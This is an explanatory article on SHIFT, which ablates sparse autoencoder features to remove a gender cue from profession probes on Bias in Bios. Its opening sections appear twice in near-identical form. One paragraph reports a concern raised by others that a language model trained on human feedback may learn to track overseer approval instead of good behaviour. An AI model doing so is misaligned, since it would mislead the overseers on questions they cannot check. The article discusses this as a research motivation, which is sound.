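# Removing spurious correlations from classifiers by ablating sparse autoencoder features

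## Classifiers that learn the wrong cue, and the tools for inspecting them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Researchers train one on labelled examples, and it learns whatever patterns predict the labels, including ones nobody intended. A spurious correlation is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training examples but is not what the classifier should detect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing a classifier's dependence on such a pattern after training, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. A person inspects the internal components behind the classifier's decisions and switches off those unrelated to the task. They tested it on a classifier that was meant to distinguish nurses from professors but had mostly learned to distinguish women from men.

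### Nurses and professors

The biographies in the SHIFT experiment come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations, collected from a public crawl of the web. The researchers searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, used the title as the label, and withheld that first sentence from the classifier. In their invented example, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse, and the classifier has to predict "nurse" from the remaining text, which mentions that she graduated from Lehigh University and has experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The researchers took a second label, gender, from the pronouns and treated it as binary, which they acknowledged is a simplification.

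Ordinary classifiers trained on this collection rely on gender. One that used only which words occur in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons as surgeons, but only 54.5% of the female ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried deleting first names and pronouns, which narrowed the gaps between men and women, though some stayed large. New classifiers could still identify the subject's gender from the scrubbed text in 65.5% to 68.2% of cases, on a sample where guessing would be right half the time. Words like "husband" and "women" still indicated gender. Too many other words correlate with gender for deleting them all to be feasible, so cleaning the input has limits even when the cue is known.

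Marks and colleagues deliberately made the problem harder by training only on male professors and female nurses from the same collection. In this **ambiguous set**, gender (the spurious cue) and profession (the intended signal) both predict the label perfectly. For testing, they drew a **balanced set** with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

Their classifier is a **probe**, a linear classifier trained on a language model's activations. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. They fed each biography to Pythia-70M, a small open model, and averaged the activation vectors of all the biography's tokens at the second-to-last layer. They then used logistic regression to fit one weight for each coordinate of the averaged vector, and the weighted sum determines whether the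 probe outputs "professor" or "nurse". They did the same with a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, but picked the layer at which the probe generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. The Gemma figures therefore describe a bad case that may not be typical.

The table shows the accuracy of both probes on the balanced set, with two hypothetical classifiers for comparison. "Gender accuracy" is how often a classifier gets the person's gender right if "professor" is read as "man" and "nurse" as "woman".

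| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Probe on Gemma-2-2B | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Imaginary: detects only gender | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Imaginary: detects only profession | 100% | 50% | 100% |

These numbers also let us calculate each probe's accuracy on the groups it saw in training and the groups it didn't. Let *a* be a probe's profession accuracy on the two groups it saw (male professors and female nurses), and *b* its profession accuracy on the two it never saw. The four groups are equal in size, so profession accuracy *P* is (*a* + *b*)/2. In the unseen groups, every answer that is wrong about profession is right about gender, so gender accuracy *G* is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2. Therefore *a* = *P* + *G* − ½ and *b* = *P* − *G* + ½. For Pythia, accuracy is 99.3% on the groups seen in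 training and 24.5% on the unseen groups. For Gemma, the figures are 99.6% and 35.8%. Anyone who tested the probes only on more male professors and female nurses would have found almost no errors and missed the problem.

The last column of the table is the **worst-group accuracy**, the lowest accuracy among the groups of test examples formed by every combination of label and cue. It reveals failures that the average hides. Gemma's probe has higher overall accuracy on profession than Pythia's but lower worst-group accuracy, because its errors are split unevenly between the two unfamiliar groups. Its accuracy is 18.2% in one and, by the same arithmetic, about 53% in the other.

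Worst-group accuracy predates SHIFT. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. Their standard network classified every training image correctly, including the rare waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy remains the primary measure in recent work such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

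Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to about 85% by training the network to minimise its loss on whichever group had the highest loss, with strong regularisation to stop it from memorising the training images. The method requires a group label for each training example and some examples in every group. The waterbird data had 56 waterbirds on land, which was enough. The ambiguous set of biographies has no male nurses or female professors, so the rule "men are professors" makes no mistakes on it. There are no misclassified examples to give more weight to, and collecting ten times as many biographies of the same two kinds would not add any.

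### Why the deciding labels may not exist

**Disambiguating labels** are labelled examples in which the cue and the intended signal point to different classes. According to Marks and colleagues, nearly every earlier method for removing spurious cues relies on them. For this task, the sensible solution would be to use examples of male nurses, which the full dataset contains but the experimenters left out. The experiment is therefore of interest only if there are other tasks where nobody can find such examples.

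Their first candidate is a task in which the classes come from different sources. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, with X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. Neural networks identified an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. A pneumonia detector trained on the pooled images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital, in Indiana.

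This problem is milder than the one in the biographies, since both hospitals had sick and healthy patients. Zech and colleagues resampled the data until the two hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, and the detector they trained on it did about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals. If one hospital had supplied all the sick patients and the other all the healthy ones, resampling could not have helped, because the hospital would have predicted the label perfectly, as gender does in the ambiguous set.

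The other candidate concerns language models trained with human feedback, where developers reward answers that a human overseer rates highly. If the training questions are easy enough for the overseer to check, "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" predict the reward equally well, and a model could learn to track either one. The two may differ later, on questions too hard for the overseer to check, and the overseer cannot supply trustworthy labels for those questions. Marks and colleagues report this as a worry that others have raised. Their experiments do not test it, and a gender cue in short biographies is a distant stand-in for it, but it explains why they wanted a method that works in the worst case, when the cue is a perfect predictor.

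They also have a more basic reason, which seems to me the best of the three.

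## Classifiers that learn the wrong cue, and the tools for inspecting them

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Researchers build one by fitting it to labelled examples, and it learns whatever patterns predict the labels. When a pattern accompanies the right answer in the training examples but is not what the classifier should detect, researchers call it a spurious correlation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing a classifier's dependence on such a pattern after training. A person inspects the internal components behind the classifier's decisions and switches off those unrelated to the task. Marks, Rager and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier that was meant to distinguish nurses from professors but had mostly learned to detect gender.

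### Nurses and professors

The biographies in that experiment come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations, collected from a public crawl of the web. The team searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, used the job title as the label, and withheld that first sentence from the classifier. In the paper's invented example, the first sentence says that Nancy Lee is a registered nurse. The classifier receives only the rest, which says that she graduated from Lehigh University and has experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, and must output "nurse". The team used pronouns to assign a second label, gender, which they treated as binary and acknowledged was a simplification.

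Ordinary classifiers fitted to this collection rely on gender. One that used only which words occur in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons as surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried deleting first names and pronouns, which narrowed the gaps between men and women, but some stayed large. New classifiers could still predict the subject's gender from the remaining text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, on a sample where random guessing would score 50%. Words like "husband" and "women" still indicated gender, and so many other words correlate with it that deleting them all would not be feasible, even though the cue is known.

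Marks and colleagues deliberately made the problem harder by keeping only male professors and female nurses from the same collection for training. In this **ambiguous set**, gender (the spurious cue) and profession (the intended signal) both predict the label perfectly. For testing, they drew a **balanced set** with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

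Their classifier is a **probe**, a linear classifier trained on a language model's activations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). They fed each biography to Pythia-70M, a small open model, and averaged the second-to-last layer's activation vectors over all tokens. Logistic regression then found one weight for each coordinate of the average, and the weighted sum determines whether the probe predicts "professor" or "nurse". They did the same with a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, but chose the layer where the probe generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. The Gemma figures therefore describe a bad case that may not be typical.

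The table gives the accuracy of both probes on the balanced set, with two hypothetical classifiers for comparison. "Gender accuracy" treats the answer "professor" as "man" and the answer "nurse" as "woman".

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Probe on Gemma-2-2B | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
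| Imaginary: detects only gender | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Imaginary: detects only profession | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The accuracy of each probe on the groups it saw in training, and on those it didn't, can be calculated from these numbers. Let *a* be its profession accuracy on the two groups it saw (male professors and female nurses), and *b* its profession accuracy on the two it didn't. The four groups are equal in size, so overall profession accuracy *P* is (*a* + *b*)/2. In the unseen groups, every answer that is wrong about profession is right about gender, so gender accuracy there is 1 − *b*, and overall gender accuracy *G* is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2. Therefore *a* = *P* + *G* − ½ and *b* = *P* − *G* + ½. For Pythia, this gives 99.3% on the groups seen in training and 24.5% on the unseen groups. For Gemma, it gives 99.6% and 35.8%. Testing these probes only on more male professors and female nurses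 would have revealed almost no errors.

The last column of the table is the **worst-group accuracy**, which is the lowest accuracy in any group when the test examples are grouped by every combination of label and cue. Average accuracy can hide poor results in one group. Gemma's probe is more accurate than Pythia's on profession overall but has a lower worst-group accuracy, because its errors are spread unevenly. It gets 18.2% right in one of the unfamiliar groups and, by the same arithmetic, about 53% in the other.

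Worst-group accuracy was in use before SHIFT. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. A standard network classified every training image correctly, including the rare waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy remains the main measure in recent work such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

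Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 84.6% by training the network to minimise its loss on whichever group was doing worst, with a strong penalty that kept it from fitting the training images perfectly. That method needs to know which group each training example belongs to, and it needs some examples in every group. The 56 waterbirds on land in the waterbird data were enough. The ambiguous set of biographies, however, has no male nurses or female professors. The rule "men are professors" makes no mistakes on it, so the method has no poorly classified group to favour, and collecting ten times as many biographies of the same two kinds would not change that.

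### Why the deciding labels may not exist

**Disambiguating labels** are labelled examples in which the cue and the intended signal point to different answers. According to Marks and colleagues, nearly every earlier method for removing spurious cues relies on them. For this task, the sensible course would be to include male nurses, since the full collection contains them and the experimenters left them out. The experiment is of interest only if there are other tasks for which nobody can get such examples.

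A classifier can learn the wrong cue when its classes come from different sources. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, with X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. Neural networks could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) A pneumonia detector trained on the pooled images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

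This problem is milder than the one in the biographies, since both hospitals had sick and healthy patients. Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that the two hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, and the performance of a detector trained on that sample did not drop significantly in Indiana. Resampling could not have helped if one hospital had supplied all the sick patients and the other all the healthy ones, because hospital and diagnosis would then have been perfectly correlated, as gender and the label are in the ambiguous set.

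The other candidate concerns language models that developers train with human feedback, rewarding answers that a human overseer rates highly. If the training questions are easy enough for the overseer to check, "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" predict the reward equally well, and a model could learn to track either one. The two may diverge later on questions too hard to check, where the overseer cannot supply trustworthy labels. Marks and colleagues report this as a worry that others have raised. Their experiments do not test it, and a gender cue in short biographies only loosely resembles it, but it explains why they wanted a method for the worst case, in which the cue is a perfect predictor.

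They also give a more basic reason that doesn't depend on either example. A cue is spurious because nobody intended the classifier to use it, regardless of how well it predicts the label. If someone had trained a gender classifier on the same ambiguous set, profession would have been the spurious cue. The data don't show which of the two the user intended, but a person who understands the task can tell, provided the classifier contains something a person can read.

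### Neurons, features and ablation

The most obvious thing to inspect is a **neuron**, which here means a single coordinate of the model's activation vector. Marks and colleagues looked at neurons with a large effect on the biography probe. One responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence that contains capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether this neuron helps the probe recognise gender or profession. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several things with no evident connection, so no single description fits it.

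A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is an attempt to find better units. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{SAE}}} f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each *v<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed direction of length one, and the nonnegative number *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is how strongly that direction is active on the current token. A direction together with its activation strength is a **feature**. The vector *b* is a constant bias, and *ε(x)* is the error, the part of *x* that the SAE fails to reproduce.

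Training pushes the SAE towards a small reconstruction error and few active features. For Pythia, the dictionary has 64 times as many directions as the activation vector has coordinates. At the layer used for the biography probe, an average of 61 features are active per token (the SAE's L0), and the reconstruction accounts for 88% of the variance in the activations. The training data was around two billion tokens of general text, with no labels for profession, gender or anything else.

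When the method works, a reader who knows the classifier's task can easily tell which features to keep. In the biography task, which is to recognise professions, one feature is active on female-related words in biographies of women and makes the model more likely to predict words like "husband" and "née". Another is active on nursing-related words, including "nurse" and "RN", and is the one to keep.

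The error term *ε(x)* is the weak spot because it has no dictionary entry or description. If it holds part of the gender information, reading the features will not reveal that part. Marks and colleagues leave the error in place when they run the model, so the right-hand side of the equation equals *x* exactly. Rewriting the activations in terms of features therefore does not by itself change what the model computes.

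**Ablating** a unit means fixing it at a constant value while the model runs and letting everything downstream respond. Suppose the female-words feature has strength 3 on some token of a nurse's biography. Zero-ablation sets the 3 to 0, which subtracts 3*v<sub>i</sub>* from the activation vector. The strength of the nursing feature on that token, the bias and the error all stay the same. Mean-ablation uses the unit's average value instead of zero. Zero is a natural choice for an SAE feature because the feature is off on most tokens. Neurons generally have no such resting state, and Marks and colleagues used the mean when they ablated neurons in the same experiment.

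### What SHIFT promises

Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT can remove a classifier's sensitivity to a spurious cue without disambiguating labels, and without anyone knowing in advance what the cue is. The second claim is bolder. It relies on the person starting from a list of the features that matter most to the classifier, where an unexpected cue should appear even if nobody thought to look for it. The demonstration raised the Pythia probe's worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 89.0%, but the experimenters had built the ambiguous set themselves and knew that the cue was gender. A blind test would have been more convincing on this point. The method also uses extra text, both to train the SAEs and to show a person what each feature responds to, although none of that text has labels for the task.

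The paper expands the acronym in two ways, as "Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming" in the introduction and with "Spurious" in place of "Sparse" where it sets out the method. Both names refer to the same procedure, which has four steps:

1. Compute which SAE features contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
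3. Ablate the features that the person judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same ambiguous set, with the ablations in place.

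## Finding the features a classifier relies on

SHIFT starts with a trained probe and must first produce a list of features short enough for a person to read. To choose them, Marks and colleagues score each feature by how much worse the probe would do without it. Ranking features by how well their activity predicts the label would be close to useless on the ambiguous set, because every feature that responds to gender, nursing or universities predicts the label there, whether or not the probe uses it.

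### Writing the features into the model

A language model does not compute SAE features when it runs. To measure their effects, Marks and colleagues replace each activation vector *x* during the run with the equivalent sum of features, bias and error. The output stays the same, but each feature strength *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* and each error is now a separate variable, or node, in the computation. They can then set a node to zero or calculate how a small change in it affects the output.

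When computing gradients, the software must treat the SAE's error as a constant. The error is calculated by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from *x*, so a small increase in a feature's strength would otherwise change the reconstruction and the error by equal and opposite amounts, giving every feature a gradient of zero. Treating the error as a constant would, on its own, also cut off the gradients for earlier layers, so the team copies the gradient at *x* straight through to them.

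They did this at many sites in each model. For Pythia, they trained SAEs on the embeddings (the vectors that first represent the tokens) and on three sites in every layer. These were the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which attention and the MLP add their outputs. For Gemma, they used the public Gemma Scope SAEs at the same three kinds of site, but left out the embeddings, for which the only available SAE was experimental and had just 4,000 features.

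Searching the early layers makes sense because a cue enters the model as words, several layers before the probe. The probe uses the residual stream after layer 4 (counting from 0). The female-words feature is in the attention output of layer 3, and the nursing feature is in the residual stream after layer 2. Up to and including the probe's position, Pythia has 16 dictionaries of 32,768 features each, or more than half a million candidates.

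### The effect of removing one feature

The exact quantity of interest is the **indirect effect** of a node *a*, a term from the study of causes that work through intermediate variables. For a single biography *x*, it is

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a;x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a=0)\big) - m(x)$$

Here do(*a* = 0) means zero-ablating the node. The metric *m* is the classifier's loss on the biography, −log *C*(*y*|*x*), where *C*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label *y*. The loss rises as this probability falls, so the indirect effect is positive if the feature was raising the probability of the correct label and negative if it was lowering it.

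The node can also be set to a value other than zero. When Marks and colleagues study grammar, they have matched inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and they set the node to the value it takes on the second input. The difference in output then comes only from the number of the noun. Biographies don't come in matched pairs. Somebody could make a pair by swapping "she" for "he", but only after guessing that gender was the problem, and SHIFT is supposed to work without that guess.

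Computing the indirect effect exactly takes one run of the model per node. Features that are off throughout a biography need no run, since ablating them changes nothing. Even so, an average of about 1,500 features are active per token across Pythia's 16 sites combined, so a single biography would take well over a thousand runs.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a much faster approximation. **Attribution patching** runs the model once, computes the slope of the metric with respect to every node in one backward pass, and assumes that each slope stays constant all the way to the ablated value:

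$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}} (0 - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here *a*<sub>clean</sub> is the node's ordinary value. The slope for a feature is the dot product of the gradient at *x* and the feature's direction *v<sub>i</sub>*.

**Integrated gradients** drops the assumption of a constant slope. It measures the slope at *N* points between the ablated value and the ordinary one, and averages:

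$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a=\alpha a_{\text{clean}}} (0 - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha \in \left\{0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\right\}$$

Marks and colleagues use *N* = 10. Their 2024 preprint omits the factor 1/*N* from this formula, but the conference version includes it. Without the factor, every score is ten times too large, which doesn't change the ranking but lets far too many features pass a fixed threshold.

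An example with invented numbers shows how the estimates differ. Suppose the probe gives the right class a probability of 0.90 on a biography. One feature at the probe's layer has an average strength of 0.4 over the biography's tokens, and the dot product of its direction with the probe's weights is 3, in favour of the right class. The probe computes a weighted sum *z*, called the logit, and converts it to a probability with 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Ablating the feature on every token lowers the logit by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, from 2.197 to 0.997, and the probability from 0.90 to about 0.73.

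| Method | Calculation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate and run again | −log 0.73 + log 0.90 | 0.209 |
| Attribution patching | slope 0.10 × 1.2 | 0.120 |
| Integrated gradients, *N* = 10 | average slope 0.182 × 1.2 | 0.219 |

The gap arises because the loss is curved. Its slope with respect to the logit has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right class. This is 0.10 before ablation, when the classifier is confident, and 0.27 once the feature is removed. Attribution patching uses the starting slope for the whole ablation, so it underestimates the effect by over 40%. Integrated gradients averages the slope at ten points along the way, but it overestimates the effect slightly because those points include the ablated end, where the slope is steepest, and omit the unablated end. Including both ends at half weight would give an estimate of 0.209.

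When the logit responds linearly, as it does here, attribution patching understates the effect of helpful features and overstates the effect of harmful ones. If the feature had pushed the logit equally far in the wrong direction, ablating it would lower the loss by 0.072, but attribution patching would again estimate 0.12. If the metric were the logit instead of the loss, one gradient would give the exact effect at the probe's layer, which is why later benchmarks need only a dot product.

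For features further from the probe, the layers in between add more curvature. Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact ablations. Attribution patching was generally good, except in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the true effects. Integrated gradients was significantly more accurate there, so they used it for their experiments. It requires computing ten slopes instead of one, and separate runs for nodes that lie downstream of one another, so the amount of computation grows with the depth of the model.

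Their check used 30 sentences from a grammar task and measured the difference in log probability between two verb forms. This difference is linear in the model's final scores, so all the error they saw came from the model's layers. In the biography task, the loss is also nonlinear, so I expect attribution patching to do somewhat worse there than their plots suggest, though their check didn't measure this.

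### From scores to a list

The same feature can be active on several tokens of a biography. In sentences built from a template, each position always plays the same role, so Marks and colleagues score a feature separately at each position. Biographies follow no template, so there they add up a feature's effects over all tokens of each biography, then average the totals over biographies to get one score per feature. For example, if a feature for "she" has effects of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.06 at three tokens of one biography and is inactive in another, its score over the two is 0.075.

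Averaging also filters out features that push every biography towards the same answer and so don't help separate the classes. A constant push towards "nurse" lowers the loss for nurses and raises it for professors, and these effects largely cancel if the classes are similar in size.

Summing a feature's effects over tokens can give the wrong total when the loss is curved. Suppose the feature in the worked example is active on twelve tokens and contributes 0.1 to the logit on each. The exact effects of ablating it on one token at a time sum to 0.126, but ablating it on all twelve at once, as SHIFT does, raises the loss by 0.209. Integrated gradients avoids this shortfall if it scales the feature down on all the tokens together. Summing over features causes the same problem. Ablating either of two features like the one in the example raises the loss by 0.209, but ablating both raises it by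 0.694. Scores of this kind are therefore useful for choosing which features to inspect, but are poor predictors of the effect of removing dozens of them.

A node enters the list if the absolute value of its average score exceeds a **node threshold**, which was 0.1 for the Pythia biography probe. Marks and colleagues call the listed nodes and the connections between them a feature circuit. They score the connections with a similar gradient calculation and a second threshold. SHIFT ablates only features, so the connections mainly help a person understand what a feature does.

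The choice of estimate can decide whether a feature passes the threshold for human review. Suppose the feature from the example has the same effect in half of the biographies and is inactive in the rest. Its true score is 0.105 and integrated gradients gives 0.110, both above the threshold. Attribution patching gives 0.06, which is below it, so the reviewer would never see the feature.

At this threshold the Pythia circuit contains 67 features and the Gemma circuit contains 46, even though Gemma is a far larger model. The 0.1 threshold is a choice, with no mathematical derivation behind it. For their grammar circuits, the team set thresholds by hand to keep the number of nodes manageable for annotation while still showing the full range of feature types. This made the circuits easier to read but left out much of what the models use for the task. The circuits for verb agreement across a relative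 clause ("The girls that the teacher sees have") had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. When everything outside the circuit was replaced with average values, each model kept only 21% of its performance on the task, where 0% is its performance with every node at its average.

SHIFT can work without a circuit that reproduces the whole behaviour, as long as the list includes the features that carry the cue. But a threshold can exclude those features. For example, a cue spread over 200 features, each with an effect of 0.02, could strongly affect the probe without any of them passing the threshold.

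Some of Gemma's features are active mainly or only on the token that marks the start of every text, and the words they promote are generally uninformative. These features can still affect the output strongly enough to score highly, but the score did not help in deciding how to treat them. Marks and colleagues could not interpret them, so they left them out of the annotation and did not ablate them.

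### What stays in the error term

The SAE errors are also nodes, and each gets a score in the same way. But a feature is one number attached to one direction, while an error is a vector, with 512 coordinates in Pythia, that can point in any direction. Its score measures how much the probe depends on the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't explain, but not what that part represents.

Across Pythia's sites, the errors account for between 1% and 17% of the variance in the activations. Those percentages are a poor measure of how much of a cue the errors contain, because a dictionary can miss a small component that the probe weights heavily or a large one that the probe ignores. The attribution score is a better guide because it measures the effect on the classifier directly. In the preprint, Marks and colleagues observed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect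 in circuits built with SAEs they judged qualitatively better, and suggested that this share could measure SAE quality.

In the grammar experiments, removing the residual stream's error nodes from the circuits severely disrupted the model, while removing those of attention and the MLPs did less damage. An error vector mixes whatever the dictionary failed to capture, so ablating it to remove gender could also remove information about profession. SHIFT therefore does not ablate the errors. If gender moves the logit by 3 and features account for 2.4 of that, ablating every gender feature still leaves an effect of 0.6, which testing on the ambiguous set would not reveal.

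The evidence on this problem comes from grammar tasks and is fairly reassuring. Marks and colleagues could eliminate the models' performance on verb agreement by ablating only a few nodes from their feature circuits, while leaving every SAE error in place. The errors evidently did not contain a working second copy of the noun's number. Gender in a biography is a harder case, because many scattered words reveal it, and a dictionary that captures pronouns well may do worse on subtler cues.

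### Does a high score predict what ablation does?

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that correlation and similar statistics do not, in general, determine what ablating a feature will do, although people who work with SAEs often use them to choose which features to ablate. Ordinary text shows how a model's output varies with the differences that occur between texts, but an ablation can move the activations in a direction that no text moves them. Two models could therefore give the same output on every available text and still respond differently to the same ablation. The ambiguous set is an extreme case because gender and profession always change together in it, while ablating a gender feature is an attempt to change gender alone.

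The experiments covered four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple sums. In one example, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Gradients from one backward pass approximately predicted both results. The example was chosen after the main analyses, so it is only an illustration, but the aggregate results agree with it. Gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change for 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect, depending on the model.

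A regression of the output on the feature's activity correctly predicted the direction of the change in output in 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The regression used only the feature's activity on the final token, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens. In a fairer test, they used each method to choose up to ten features per task and ablated the whole set on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or regression coefficient in every combination of model and task.

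Gradient estimates become unreliable for large changes. Guo and colleagues also added multiples of a feature's direction to the activations. With steps as large as the feature's maximum activation, the true effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size for 4% to 24% of the features, depending on the model. With steps five times as large, this was true of 65% to 74% of the features. Zero-ablating one feature on one token changes its activation by at most its maximum, which corresponds to the smaller steps. SHIFT ablates many features on every token, and these experiments are weaker evidence that gradient estimates are accurate for that kind of change.

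A high attribution score therefore predicts that ablation will have an effect, at least for single features and for outputs like those tested, which did not include classifier outputs. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) provides some evidence closer to the biographies. It compared attribution-based and correlation-based ways of locating demographic bias in Gemma-2-9B. Ablating well-targeted SAE features reduced the bias without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups, and ablating features chosen by attribution reduced biases linking race and gender to professions.

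The Pythia circuit contains features for both the cue and the intended signal, because ablating either kind raises the probe's loss on the ambiguous set. More accurate scores would not change this. Many of the circuit's features detect gendered pronouns or names, and a few respond to nursing or to passages about science and academia.

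## Judging the features, removing them and retraining

Marks and colleagues next went through the Pythia probe's 67 features and the Gemma probe's 46 by hand, judging whether what each feature responds to should influence a guess about someone's profession. The person judging has to understand what the classifier is for, but doesn't need to suspect that gender is the problem.

### What the judge sees

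They read the features on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature of many SAEs. Each page shows the passages that activate the feature most strongly, taken from a large body of general text. It also lists the feature's promoted tokens, which are the words the feature directly makes the model more likely to output next.

The passages and promoted tokens for the female-words feature both relate to gender, and neither helps to tell a nurse from a professor, so Marks and colleagues ablated the feature. They kept the nursing feature because it relates to the task. They qualify both judgments with "probably", which seems right because a judge sees what a feature responds to in general text and has to infer what it contributes to the classifier.

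The feature for passages about science and academia is less directly tied to profession. Such passages need not contain a job title, but they appear in a professor's biography because of the professor's work, and Marks and colleagues count the feature as one that carries profession information.

A judge assesses whether a feature is relevant to the profession, not whether it helps predict it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, an online critique of the experiment, reprints a nurse's biography from the dataset, which mentions near its end that she is the mother of two and sits on the board of a youth hockey association. A feature that responds to mentions of a person's children could well improve the guess "nurse" on the ambiguous set, and perhaps slightly on biographies in general. A judge would still reject it, because a person's children have no bearing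 on whether she is a nurse.

By this standard, Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features (82%) and 43 of the 46 Gemma features (93%) irrelevant. The proportions are high because both probes had mostly learned gender.

Marks and colleagues stress that they used no additional biographies, not even unlabelled ones. However, a large corpus will include male nurses, which the ambiguous set lacks, so a judge may see the nursing feature active in a passage about a man. The extra text probably matters little on this task, because even in a female nurse's biography, a judge can tell the two features apart: one is active on "she" and the other on "RN". A judge might depend on the corpus much more for a cue that isn't tied to particular words, such as a writing style.

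### What ablation does to the probe

Marks and colleagues zero-ablated the rejected features and tested the same probe on the balanced set without changing its weights. They then retrained the probe by running the ablated model over the ambiguous set, collecting the new averaged activations, and fitting a linear classifier to the same labels. This step changed only the probe's weights. The only part of SHIFT they tuned on the balanced set was the choice of Gemma layer.

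The table gives results on the balanced set, in percent. The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set with true profession labels, so it indicates how well a linear classifier can do at that layer when its training data has no spurious correlation. The random run and the feature skyline are controls.

| Model | Run | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
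| Pythia | Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| Pythia | SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Pythia | SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Pythia | Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Pythia | Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |
| Gemma | Original probe | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma | Random features ablated | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma | SHIFT | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemma | SHIFT and retraining | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
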